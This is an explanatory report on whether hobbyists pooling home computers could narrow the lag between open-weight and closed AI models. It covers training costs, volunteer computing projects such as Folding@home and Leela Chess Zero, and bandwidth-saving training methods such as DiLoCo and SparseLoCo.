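# Could Hobbyists' Pooled Computing Power Drive Rapid Gains in Open AI Models?

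## The question and the technical background

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify, because its developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google publish such models. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, run only on machines that the developer or its partners control, and customers use them through an app or a programming interface. Large developers train both kinds in data centers full of specialized chips. But individuals also own a good deal of computing power in their home gaming graphics cards, and researchers and startups have spent years working out how to train models on scattered machines connected by the ordinary internet.

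Forecasting whether hobbyists could use such methods to improve open-weight models quickly is easier in three parts. Could hobbyists pre-train a strong model, which means training one from scratch? Could they improve models that laboratories have already released? Could they find better training methods?

The answers may well differ because the requirements are different. Pre-training a strong model takes an enormous amount of computation. Improving a released model can take as little as one evening on one graphics card, but someone else has to release a good model first. Developing a new method may need only small experiments, but closed laboratories can read about it too, so a public discovery could speed up everyone's progress and leave open-weight models as far behind as before.

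### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Open-weight and closed models both improve from month to month whatever hobbyists do, so improvement alone is a poor test of hobbyists' effect. In this report, a gain counts as "rapid" if it reduces how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the most recent measurement of that lag, using an index that scores models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best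 closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

By this definition, the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. It was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, and it grew to 93 days because no better open-weight model followed. To narrow the lag, a hobbyist project would have to publish a model that matches a level closed models reached more recently. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days behind on its release, DeepSeek-R1 at 130 and Kimi K3 at 95. A single release that cut the lag by a month would be within this ordinary variation, so a lasting cut would be more meaningful.

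Other estimates are somewhat larger. The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January, on its own index of capabilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on a fit to data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's dated list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes lags of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. Three to four months seems a fair estimate for general ability, with half a year or more in some specialties. These figures compare only public models. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka points out, so open models are probably further behind the most capable systems in existence.

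### How training works and what it costs

A language model is a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, also called parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Training starts from random weights. At each step, the computer feeds in a batch of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A formula measures the error in these predictions by comparing them with the actual text. The computer then works backward through the model to calculate how a small change to each weight would alter the error. Together, these values are called the gradient. The computer adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then starts the next step with a new batch.

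Developers usually train a model in two phases. In pre-training, which is usually the more expensive phase, the model learns to predict text from trillions of tokens. Post-training covers all the later work that makes the model useful. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

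People count the cost of training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A standard rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of FLOP that training requires per weight for each token. In the forward calculation, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward calculation takes twice as many, as Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) notes, which adds 4 more. The rule ignores some smaller computations. For "mixture of experts" models, which use only a fraction of their weights on any given token, the formula should include only the active weights.

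A run from 2026 makes a good worked example. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model that an open research project began training in September on donated computing power. It has 535 billion parameters in total, 23 billion of them active, and its training data comes to 18 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

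Nvidia rates its H100, a common data-center chip, at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the kind of arithmetic used in training. Real runs reach only part of that speed, and at 40 percent utilization a single H100 would need about 200 years to complete Open Athena's pre-training. Open Athena expected to finish on December 1, after about three months, which would take around 800 H100s working together.

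That is roughly the scale of a strong open-weight model, or a little below it. Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, released the following month. Its estimate for the closed model Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶, about a hundred times as much, although it labels that number speculative.

### Why training usually happens in one building

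To be useful, eight hundred chips must train one model together. In the simplest way of combining them, data parallelism, every node (one participant's machine, or a group of machines acting as one) holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The nodes then average their gradients, so that all copies make the same change and stay identical. They do this at every step, and a gradient has one entry per weight, so each exchange is as large as the model.

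Epoch AI estimated how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 over home internet connections. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With batches of 63 million tokens, that takes about 235,000 steps. At each step, a node has to send and receive one 32-bit number per parameter, or about 43 trillion bits in total. At a typical home upload speed of around 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years, nearly all of it spent transferring data.

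A data center can handle the same traffic. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, a survey of the field by Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), puts the links between servers in a cluster at over 200 gigabits per second, more than 3,000 times the home figure. Chips within one server exchange data at over 500 gigabytes per second, about 67,000 times the home figure. A data center also has many such links side by side. A current Nvidia rack with 72 chips has 72 external ports of 400 gigabits per second each, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. Using all of them at once, the rack could move those 43 trillion bits in about 1.5 seconds.

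A faster internet connection doesn't make the simple method practical either. Epoch AI calculates that on a business line of 10 gigabits per second, keeping each exchange to one second would limit the model to about 560 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the size of DeepSeek-V3. Large training runs also tend to split individual matrix multiplications among several chips, which requires so much communication that developers normally do it only on closely connected machines.

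Besides having slow connections, home machines differ in speed and memory, their owners switch them off, and a stranger's node might return wrong results. Epoch AI regards the other problems as serious engineering challenges that won't ultimately prevent training at scale, and slow connections as the more important obstacle. The 5,000-year figure describes only the most naive approach. Much of the research on decentralized training is about communicating less often, or sending less each time, without making the model worse.

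### Company networks, pooled data-center chips and home machines

The phrase "decentralized training" covers arrangements that have little in common beyond distance.

One is a single company linking its own data centers. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two sites 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft plans a network of large data centers in different regions for the same purpose. Such companies can avoid the bandwidth problem by laying dedicated optical fiber instead of using the public internet. Epoch AI sketched an extreme case, with 23 sites along 4,800 kilometers of fiber exchanging gradients at every step. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of constructing the data centers. This is good evidence that geography won't stop large companies, but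 it isn't evidence about hobbyists, who can't lay fiber between their houses.

Many separate owners can also pool data-center chips over the internet. A startup, a university group and a few individuals might each contribute a server, owned or rented by the hour. The run is decentralized because nobody controls the whole, but the hardware is professional and often has a much faster connection than a home. A hobbyist who joins by renting chips is contributing money, and the number of gaming cards in people's homes doesn't affect how far such contributions can grow.

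Most people picture individuals pooling their home machines, which is technically the hardest case. The graphics cards have less memory, uploads are limited to household internet speeds, and nodes constantly join and leave during a training run, which is known as churn.

Published research often groups pooled professional chips with pooled home machines. Dong and colleagues distinguish "organizational" decentralization, within one well-resourced institution, from "community-driven" decentralization, which covers researchers' local servers, rented cloud machines and volunteers. They list the hardware used in 17 selected community-driven studies, and only six entries include any gaming card. The others include data-center chips or rented cloud machines, in one case 400 chips on discounted cloud servers that the provider could reclaim at any time. The software from these experiments may also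 work on home machines, and some of its designers planned for slow connections and unreliable machines. But a successful run on rented chips doesn't show that volunteers could supply the same computing power with their home machines.

The distinction also matters for policy, because proposals to regulate AI through computing power often rely on large training runs happening in a few places that governments can find.

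### The models hobbyists start from

Most strong open-weight models come from companies. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. The developers it names are nearly all firms: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others in China; Meta, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI in the United States; and Mistral in Europe. Exceptions include the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI and the Marin project. Marin is open, but it is not a hobbyist effort run on home hardware, because the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife donated its computing power.

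Chinese companies have the largest share. Their models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models. More relevant to hobbyists, 70 percent of the fine-tunes and other adaptations that appeared in February 2026 used a Chinese model as their base, and nearly all of those used Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese models are also widely used on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten models that processed the most text there in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

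Download figures show that individuals are very active in open AI, but mostly in work on models that others pre-trained. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and attributed about a third of recent ones to models from users with no affiliation. Their data include image, speech and video models as well as text, and image generation has an especially large amateur following. They also describe a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune or repackage models that others built. A download of a repackaged Qwen model can count toward the person who repackaged it, even though Alibaba paid for the training.

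People who work at home usually start further behind the frontier than the headline lag of three or four months suggests, because Kimi K3.1 Pro and its rivals are far too large for a gaming card. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which fit on such cards, account for about three quarters of all downloads in Lambert and Brand's data.

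Companies usually don't release everything they used to build a model. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none described its training data as fully as the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Hobbyists can download the weights and continue training them, but they can't repeat the pre-training with one improvement of their own. If the company keeps its next model closed, they have to look for another base model.

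## What volunteer computing has achieved

In volunteer computing, people install a research project's program on their own machines, and the program uses spare capacity to work through small pieces of a large calculation. The practice long predates large language models, and after more than two decades, researchers have good figures on how many people donate computing power, how quickly they join and how long they stay.

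### SETI@home, BOINC and Folding@home

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched SETI@home on May 17, 1999, to search radio telescope recordings for signals from other civilizations. Heavy news coverage in the first year brought in volunteers quickly, and more than five million people took part in the first ten years, according to *Status of the UC-Berkeley SETI Efforts* (2011). *SETI@home* (2025), by Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, reports that participation peaked at about a million active people and then gradually declined. The project had 350,000 active computers in 2006 and 140,000 in 2020, when it stopped sending out work.

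The network became faster even as it shrank, because volunteers bought better computers and the project learned to use their graphics cards. Its speed rose from 0.1 quadrillion (10¹⁵) FLOP per second in 2006 to 0.6 quadrillion in 2020. Those 140,000 computers might have matched ten H100s, about one server's worth of chips. Their combined speed was lower than a single H100's rating, but that rating is for less precise arithmetic than SETI@home used. Korpela and colleagues estimate the project's total output at roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a quarter of what Open Athena's current model needs. That estimate looks high, since 21 years at the 2020 speed would give only 4 × 10²³.

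The Berkeley team also built BOINC, a general platform that any research group can use to distribute work to volunteers. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019) reported about 30 projects and 700,000 active devices, with a combined speed of 93 quadrillion FLOP per second. A project running at one quadrillion FLOP per second cost the scientists around $100,000 a year, with volunteers paying for the hardware and electricity. Anderson calculated that the same capacity on Amazon's cloud would cost $42 million.

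Anderson thought BOINC could grow more than a thousandfold, because studies suggested that 5 to 10 percent of people who learn about volunteer computing take part. At the time, BOINC used roughly one in 3,000 of the world's more than two billion desktop and laptop computers. Most of the unused capacity belonged to people who had never heard of BOINC or had no strong reason to join.

Folding@home had the most dramatic surge in participation. It simulates how proteins move to help researchers study diseases and look for drugs. It started in October 2000 and attracted more than 40,000 participants in about a year, according to *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009). At the beginning of 2020 it had about 30,000 active devices. After it turned to the coronavirus, it grew to over a million in less than three months, as Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues report in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale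 to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (2021).

The pandemic gave people an obvious reason to help Folding@home, but IPS News also mentions two lucky circumstances. SETI@home had just announced that it was closing, which left tens of thousands of volunteers looking for a new project, and on March 13 Nvidia publicly asked owners of gaming cards to join. So many did that they overloaded Folding@home's servers, and the project ran out of simulations to hand out.

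The usually quoted peak for Folding@home is 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, in April 2020. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) cites it, and forecasters still use it as a guide to what volunteers might supply. The figure is in "x86" FLOP, an estimate of how many operations an ordinary processor would need for the same calculation. This is usually higher than the count of "native" FLOP, the operations a device really performs, because graphics cards can do some operations in one step that take a processor many. Zimmerman and colleagues made a more cautious estimate of 1.01 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, from about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million processor cores. They counted the devices active within three days and assumed that each was slower than a card from before 2015. Technology companies also belong to the Folding@home community,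 so even this estimate doesn't measure home hardware alone.

The volunteers didn't stay, and the network's computing power fell. Measured in x86 FLOP per second, it was 146 quadrillion in January 2019 (*Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*, 2020) and 2,430 quadrillion at the peak. It had dropped to 220 quadrillion by the time of *A Trust-Based Approach for Volunteer-Based Distributed Computing* (Hofmann, 2021). At the end of October 2025 it was about 25 quadrillion, 1 percent of the peak and well below the level before the pandemic.

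The reason they left is less clear. In a 2025 discussion on the project's forum, *Historical TFLOPS stats*, one regular blames the first power bills. Another puts recent participation at 8,000 to 12,000 active users, counting anyone who finishes at least one work unit a week. Folding@home still produces research, and its *Happy 2026! (belated)* (2026) mentions that Microsoft trained a generative model on the project's data. But a project to train AI models on donated hardware couldn't count on a surge like the one in spring 2020. It would need a cause that people cared about as much, and would have to finish before they lost interest.

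### Why these tasks suit volunteers

A SETI@home work unit, the piece of the problem that one computer handled at a time, contained 107 seconds of recording from a narrow band of frequencies. It was about half a megabyte and took an ordinary processor more than two hours to analyze, or an Nvidia graphics card about nine minutes. The computer then sent back a short list of unusual signals. It didn't need results from any other computer. If someone switched off their machine and left it off, the server could send the same unit to somebody else.

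Each moment of a protein's motion follows from the one before, which makes a single long simulation hard to divide among volunteers' machines. Researchers therefore ran many short simulations from different starting shapes and combined the results statistically. For the coronavirus, Zimmerman and colleagues used the results of each batch of simulations to choose promising starting shapes for the next. The batches had to run in order, but the simulations within a batch were independent. A volunteer's machine contacted the server only at the start and end of a unit of work, which took from tens of minutes to a few days to compute.

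Independent units are also easy to check. Volunteers' computers sometimes return wrong results because of overheating or faulty software, and a few people cheat to climb the rankings of top contributors. BOINC can send each unit to two unrelated computers and accept the answer if they agree. If they don't, it sends the unit to a third. Different processors round numbers slightly differently, so SETI@home allowed small discrepancies, such as 1 percent in a signal's power. Running every unit twice wastes half the computing power, but the project later exempted computers with a good record from most of the checks, which cut the waste to a few percent.

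Pre-training has almost none of these advantages. The nodes can divide up the text in a batch, but each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so in simple data parallelism the nodes have to exchange gradients before any of them can continue. A late node either holds up the rest or contributes a gradient for weights that have since changed. A second node could still repeat the first one's calculation as a check, but unless it did so before the next step, an error could already be in the model. One BOINC project, MLC@Home, avoided these problems by having volunteers train many small, separate models, but that doesn't help anyone who wants one large model.

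### Game-playing networks

Volunteers have come closest to matching a leading AI laboratory in board games. In October 2017, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go only by playing against itself. Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi with a program called AlphaZero.

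A neural network takes a position as input and estimates who will win and which moves are worth considering. A search program uses these estimates to look ahead and choose a move. The program plays many games against itself this way, and training then adjusts the network to better predict the moves the search chose and the final results. The improved network plays the next round of games.

Most of the computation goes into playing games. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's own AI chips to generate AlphaZero's games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Because the games don't depend on each other and their records are small, volunteers' home computers can generate them, while a central machine does the training, where the order of steps matters.

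The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero on this principle in late 2017. He estimated that repeating AlphaGo Zero's training on ordinary hardware would take about 1,700 years. Volunteers' computers downloaded the latest network, had it play games against itself and uploaded the records. A server used the games to train new candidate networks, which the volunteers' computers then tested against the current best. A candidate replaced the current best if it won at least 55 percent of their games. Leela Zero became one of the strongest Go programs in the world before the project wound down in early 2021.

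In early 2018, Gary Linscott, a developer of the chess program Stockfish, adapted Leela Zero to chess as Leela Chess Zero. According to Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang vs Leela Chess Zero*, the program played more than 4.6 million games against itself on volunteers' computers in its first months. DeepMind's chips had generated 44 million chess games in nine hours, a pace at which 4.6 million would take less than an hour. In November 2018, one of the developers reported a gain of 2,900 Elo points over 10 million games and 330 successive networks. (Elo is the standard chess rating scale, on which a lead of 100 points means scoring about 64 percent.) Most of the 2,900-point gain was easy to make because the first network played at random.

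Leela's tournament results are more impressive. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* lists the program's record in the Top Chess Engine Championship, a long-running contest between chess programs. In August 2018, Leela finished third in the third division. By February 2019 it had reached the final, where it lost to Stockfish 49½ to 50½. It beat Stockfish 53½ to 46½ in May 2019 and 52½ to 47½ in April 2020, though Stockfish won the next season.

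Nobody can say exactly how this compares with AlphaZero, because DeepMind never released the program. AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish 8, a version from 2016, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Leela Chess Zero won by a smaller margin, but against a version of Stockfish with over two more years of improvements. The hardware and time limits also differed. The volunteers had probably caught up with the 2017 AlphaZero by the middle of 2019, about a year and a half after DeepMind described it.

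Stockfish, the opponent in those finals, is an open-source project that also relies on donated computing power. Since 2013 its developers have tested changes with Fishtest, which Linscott created. A contributor submits a change to the program, and volunteers' computers play fast games between the changed and unchanged versions until the results clearly favor accepting or rejecting it. Many useful changes add only a couple of Elo points. A gain of two points raises the expected score from 50 to about 50.3 percent, and distinguishing that from luck takes tens of thousands of games. No individual contributor could routinely run such tests at home, but together the volunteers' computers have played billions of games. Stockfish adopted a small neural network of its own in 2020, and its developers later trained it partly on Leela Chess Zero's games.

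David Wu improved the training method for his Go program, KataGo, before seeking volunteers' help. In 2019 he trained a network for 19 days on fewer than 30 data-center graphics cards. It played 4.2 million games and surpassed ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation Facebook had used to train that program on 2,000 cards. The better method thus did as much as a fiftyfold increase in donated hardware would have, and Wu found it with professional equipment but no large laboratory. He opened a new run to volunteers in November 2020, and they have since made KataGo considerably stronger.

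These projects had advantages that language models lack. The networks were small. *Leela Chess Zero*, a 2018 article from the chess publisher ChessBase, called the program's network file "huge" at just over 80 megabytes, which a home connection can download in seconds. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 2.7 terabytes at 32 bits each, more than 30,000 times as much. The rules of chess also determine who has won, so the program can produce reliable training data for as long as volunteers run it. Pre-training a language model requires trillions of tokens of existing text, and no such rule determines whether an essay is good. Mathematics and programming are closer to chess because software can often check an answer. Some projects now have scattered machines generate a language model's rollouts, its scored attempts at tasks, much as volunteers' machines generated games for chess programs.

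Perhaps most importantly, DeepMind had already shown that the method worked and explained how to do it. When the full AlphaZero paper came out in December 2018, the Leela Chess Zero project told its followers that the supplementary material included pseudocode for the training. The volunteers still had to solve many engineering problems, but they didn't risk years of donated computing on an idea that might fail. DeepMind also wasn't trying to stay ahead of them at chess, whereas volunteers building a language model would be trying to catch up with companies that release stronger models every few months and keep many of their methods secret.

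### First attempts with language models

In 2021, Diskin and colleagues, from Yandex, Hugging Face and several universities, ran an early test of whether volunteers could train a single language model together. They chose Bengali, which has over 230 million native speakers but had few models, and recruited 30 Bengali-speaking volunteers and 10 others. Their model, sahajBERT, learned to fill in missing words. It couldn't hold a conversation, but researchers could adapt it to tasks such as sorting news articles.

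The training system, DeDLOC, made two main changes to simple data parallelism. It used very large batches, so that devices communicated less often, and let each device process examples at its own pace until the group had completed a batch. It also divided the work of averaging gradients according to each participant's connection. Someone with a fast connection and no graphics card could help by doing only the averaging. In a controlled test with 16 cloud machines, slow and uneven connections made training about 2.5 times slower. Dividing the averaging to suit the connections, then adding four helpers without graphics cards and eight part-time machines, brought training back to 74 percent of its speed with fast connections.

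sahajBERT's 40 participants contributed time on 91 devices, with 15 to 35 usually active at once. Half the devices contributed less than about a day and a half of computing. The organizers gave instructions for using free cloud services and added 16 rented cloud graphics cards themselves, so the devices weren't all home computers. Participants had to be on an approved list, so the run was not permissionless, meaning open to anyone who meets the technical requirements. Training took eight days, whereas eight data-center cards in one place would have needed about two weeks.

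The model was good for its size. On classifying Bengali news, sahajBERT scored 92.0 percent, compared with 90.1 percent for XLM-R, a model covering 100 languages and trained on 500 data-center cards. XLM-R was slightly better at recognizing names of people and places, scoring 96.5 against 95.5. On both tasks, sahajBERT beat two smaller models that covered Bengali.

A group of volunteers trained a competitive model, sahajBERT, over the internet, and its learning curve was almost identical, step for step, to that of the same training on ordinary data-center hardware. But communication was unusually easy because sahajBERT reuses the same weights in every layer. It therefore has only 17 million parameters, and its gradients are tiny relative to the computation it needs. Even with such small gradients, the average volunteer device transferred about 7 gigabytes an hour, and DeepSeek-V3 has almost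 40,000 times as many parameters. Diskin and colleagues also left open how best to recruit people. Native speakers of a neglected language have an obvious reason to help, but volunteers may be less committed to a general-purpose model that competes with free chatbots.

BigScience's *Petals*, which appeared in 2022, uses volunteers' machines mainly to run large models that others have trained. Each machine loads some of a model's layers and passes its results to machines that hold the next ones, so people can run or fine-tune a model far too large for any one of their graphics cards. The machines pass along little data for each token, but each token has to go through the whole chain before the next one can start. BigScience reports top speeds of 6 tokens per second for Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) and 4 per second for Falcon (180 billion).

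That is about as fast as people read, and it was good enough for the chatbots of the time. Many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and 10,000 tokens at 6 per second would take almost half an hour. The newest model advertised on the Petals website is Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024. Volunteers may still be serving models on the network, but it doesn't appear to have kept up with the open-weight models people want to use in 2026.

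## Training many copies of a model over slow connections

If nodes exchanged gradients after every step, training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over home connections would take about 5,000 years. Nodes can avoid most of that delay by training separately for a while and then combining their results. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea back to 1993. Researchers have since reinvented it several times, under names such as local SGD and federated averaging, often to train fairly small models on data that stays on people's own devices. Google DeepMind designed a version for language models called DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication). Several of the largest training runs over the internet have used DiLoCo or a method derived from it.

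### How DiLoCo works

Every node starts a round with the same shared weights, written θ. It trains its own copy for H steps on its own text, without contacting the other nodes. For these steps it uses AdamW, the most common optimizer for language models. (An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights.) Node i ends up with weights θᵢ and calculates its pseudo-gradient, the difference between its weights before and after the round:

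Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ

The old weights come first because a gradient points toward greater error, and training subtracts it. The nodes then share their pseudo-gradients and average them. With M nodes, the average is

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M

A second, "outer" optimizer uses this average to update the shared weights:

v_new = βv + Δ

θ_new = θ − α(Δ + βv_new)

Here v is the momentum, a fading sum of earlier updates that starts at zero. With the usual β of 0.9, an update keeps 90 percent of its original strength after one round and 81 percent after two. Changes that point the same way round after round therefore build up, while changes that go back and forth largely cancel. The number α sets the step size. All nodes begin the next round from θ_new.

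If β is 0 and α is 1, the formula averages the copies' weights, a method called federated averaging. Momentum clearly improves the result. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) trained a 512-million-parameter model both ways. Its final loss, the measure of prediction error, was 2.76 with momentum and 2.87 without, compared with 2.69 for ordinary data parallelism.

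In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) first tested the method on a model of 150 million parameters, with eight nodes that exchanged updates every 500 steps. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02. Simple data parallelism reached 15.30 with the same data and computation but 500 times as much communication. Making eight times as many updates in sequence at the normal batch size gave 14.72 but took eight times as long. Giving each node a different kind of text made little difference to the final result, which is encouraging for volunteers with their own data. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent.

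This saving is still too small for large models on home connections. With an exchange every 500 steps, the DeepSeek-V3 run would need 470 exchanges of about eight days each, which would take roughly ten years in total. Charles and colleagues simulated the same model with an exchange every 300 steps and found that nodes would need connections of 1.7 gigabits per second to spend even half their time computing. A typical home upload speed is 28 times slower.

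### Spreading out the traffic and tolerating absent nodes

The simplest way to shrink an exchange is quantization, which means storing each number in fewer bits. INTELLECT-1, an early run over the internet, used 8 bits per number instead of 32. Using 4 bits would reduce the ten years to about sixteen months.

In basic DiLoCo, nodes stop training while they communicate, and the connection sits idle the rest of the time. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Google DeepMind, 2025) addresses this by dividing the model's weights into fragments and synchronizing them at different times. Each fragment still crosses the network once every H steps, so the total traffic is the same, but the peaks are much lower. The nodes also keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the combined result a few steps late. A short delay barely affects quality, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo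 for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that Streaming DiLoCo with 4-bit values needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of simple data parallelism.

Streaming DiLoCo still requires all the nodes to keep pace with one another, so if one machine slows down or disappears, the others may have to wait. Decoupled DiLoCo removes this requirement by adding a central "syncer", a program that runs on ordinary processors and keeps the shared weights. Each group of chips, or "learner", trains at its own speed and reports how many steps and tokens it has completed since it last received each fragment of the weights. When a fragment is due to be synchronized, the syncer needs reports from only a minimum number of learners, which was one in most of the experiments. It then waits briefly for others, as long as the wait won't hold up training.

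The syncer gives each learner's contribution a weight of

tokens × (tokens / steps)

A learner that has processed twice as many tokens in the same number of steps counts four times as much, and an absent learner is not counted. When it returns, it takes the current weights and continues training.

Google's team tested this on a model of 5 billion parameters, simulating the failures that would occur among 1.2 million chips if each broke down about once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for data parallelism that could drop failed chips and continue. Average scores on text benchmarks were almost identical, at 69.8 and 69.7. In a separate test with chips of different speeds, the syncer often used a single learner's update at a time without the brief wait, and the average text score fell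 from 55.3 to 51.4.

Google also quadrupled the number of learners for parts of a run, which cut training time to 62 percent of the original with no meaningful change in scores. A volunteer network would need this flexibility, but Google never used more than 16 learners, each a group of its own data-center chips. Google DeepMind (2026) also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which is 33 to 83 times a typical home upload speed.

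### SparseLoCo: sending only the largest changes

Another way to reduce traffic is to send only part of each update. With DeMo ("decoupled momentum"), a method from the startup Nous Research, nodes communicate at every step but send only the largest components of their accumulated changes. They keep the smaller ones until these have grown large enough to send. Before selecting components, DeMo applies a mathematical transform, similar to the one in JPEG image compression, to each block of values. Sarfi and colleagues point out that DeMo doesn't combine naturally with adaptive optimizers like AdamW.

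Sarfi and colleagues, from the startup Covenant AI and several Montreal universities and institutes, combined this selective sending with DiLoCo's long stretches of local training. The result is SparseLoCo. At the end of a round, node i has its pseudo-gradient Δᵢ and a stored remainder eᵢ, which contains changes it didn't send in earlier rounds. It then calculates

uᵢ = βeᵢ + Δᵢ

sᵢ = Q(Top-k(uᵢ))

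eᵢ_new = uᵢ − sᵢ

and the nodes update the shared weights with the average of what they sent:

θ_new = θ − α(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_M) / M

"Top-k" means keeping the k values furthest from zero and setting the rest to zero. SparseLoCo does this separately in each chunk of 4,096 values, so a few layers with unusually large changes can't fill the whole message.

Q is the quantization, which rounds every value a node sends to one of four levels, the most that 2 bits can distinguish. To choose the levels, the node divides the range of values into four equal intervals and uses the average of the values in each interval as a level. It sends the list of levels with the update. In Sarfi and colleagues' tests, a 512-million-parameter model had the same final loss, 2.70, with 2-bit values as with full 32-bit values. With 1-bit values, training failed, and the loss was 4.79.

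The remainder eᵢ provides "error feedback" by storing the values that Top-k left out and the rounding errors in the values the node sent. With β at 0.95, the remainder fades slowly. If the same small change to a weight recurs every round, the stored amount can grow to as much as 20 times that change, since 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … adds up to 20. It usually becomes large enough to send well before then. Changes that reverse direction from round to round mostly cancel, so the node may never send them.

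Error feedback resembles DiLoCo's outer momentum in that both accumulate changes over many rounds, so SparseLoCo drops the momentum and relies on error feedback alone. Adding Top-k and error feedback to DiLoCo without removing the momentum worked badly. On a model of 178 million parameters, it raised the loss from 2.97 to 3.30, while SparseLoCo reached 2.91. Sarfi and colleagues suspect that momentum keeps repeating the few large changes that each node sends until they dominate training.

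The comparison below is for the 512-million-parameter model with eight nodes. The totals are the size of each node's update multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Size of one update | Exchanges | Total per node | Final loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data parallelism | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,490 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
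| SparseLoCo | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

SparseLoCo's developers ran this comparison and tuned the rival methods themselves, so some caution is reasonable. Still, cutting traffic almost 900-fold while raising the loss by 0.01 is impressive. Sending more wouldn't necessarily have helped. SparseLoCo did best here when it sent about 3 percent of the values, and its loss rose to 2.77 at 25 percent. If a node sends nearly everything, little remains in eᵢ to act as momentum.

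### A worked example with 72 billion parameters

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used SparseLoCo to train a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet. At 4 bytes per parameter, a full update would be 288 GB and would take nearly eleven hours to upload from a typical home.

SparseLoCo sent 64 of every 4,096 values, or about 1.1 billion values in total. Each value needed 2 bits for its level and 12 bits for its position in the chunk, because 12 bits can number exactly 4,096 positions. The calculation is

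1.125 billion × 14 bits ≈ 15.75 billion bits ≈ 2 GB

which is 146 times smaller than the full update. A home connection could upload it in about four and a half minutes. Most of the message now consists of positions. In theory, about 7.4 bits per position would be enough, but Lidin and colleagues found that approaching this limit added too much overhead.

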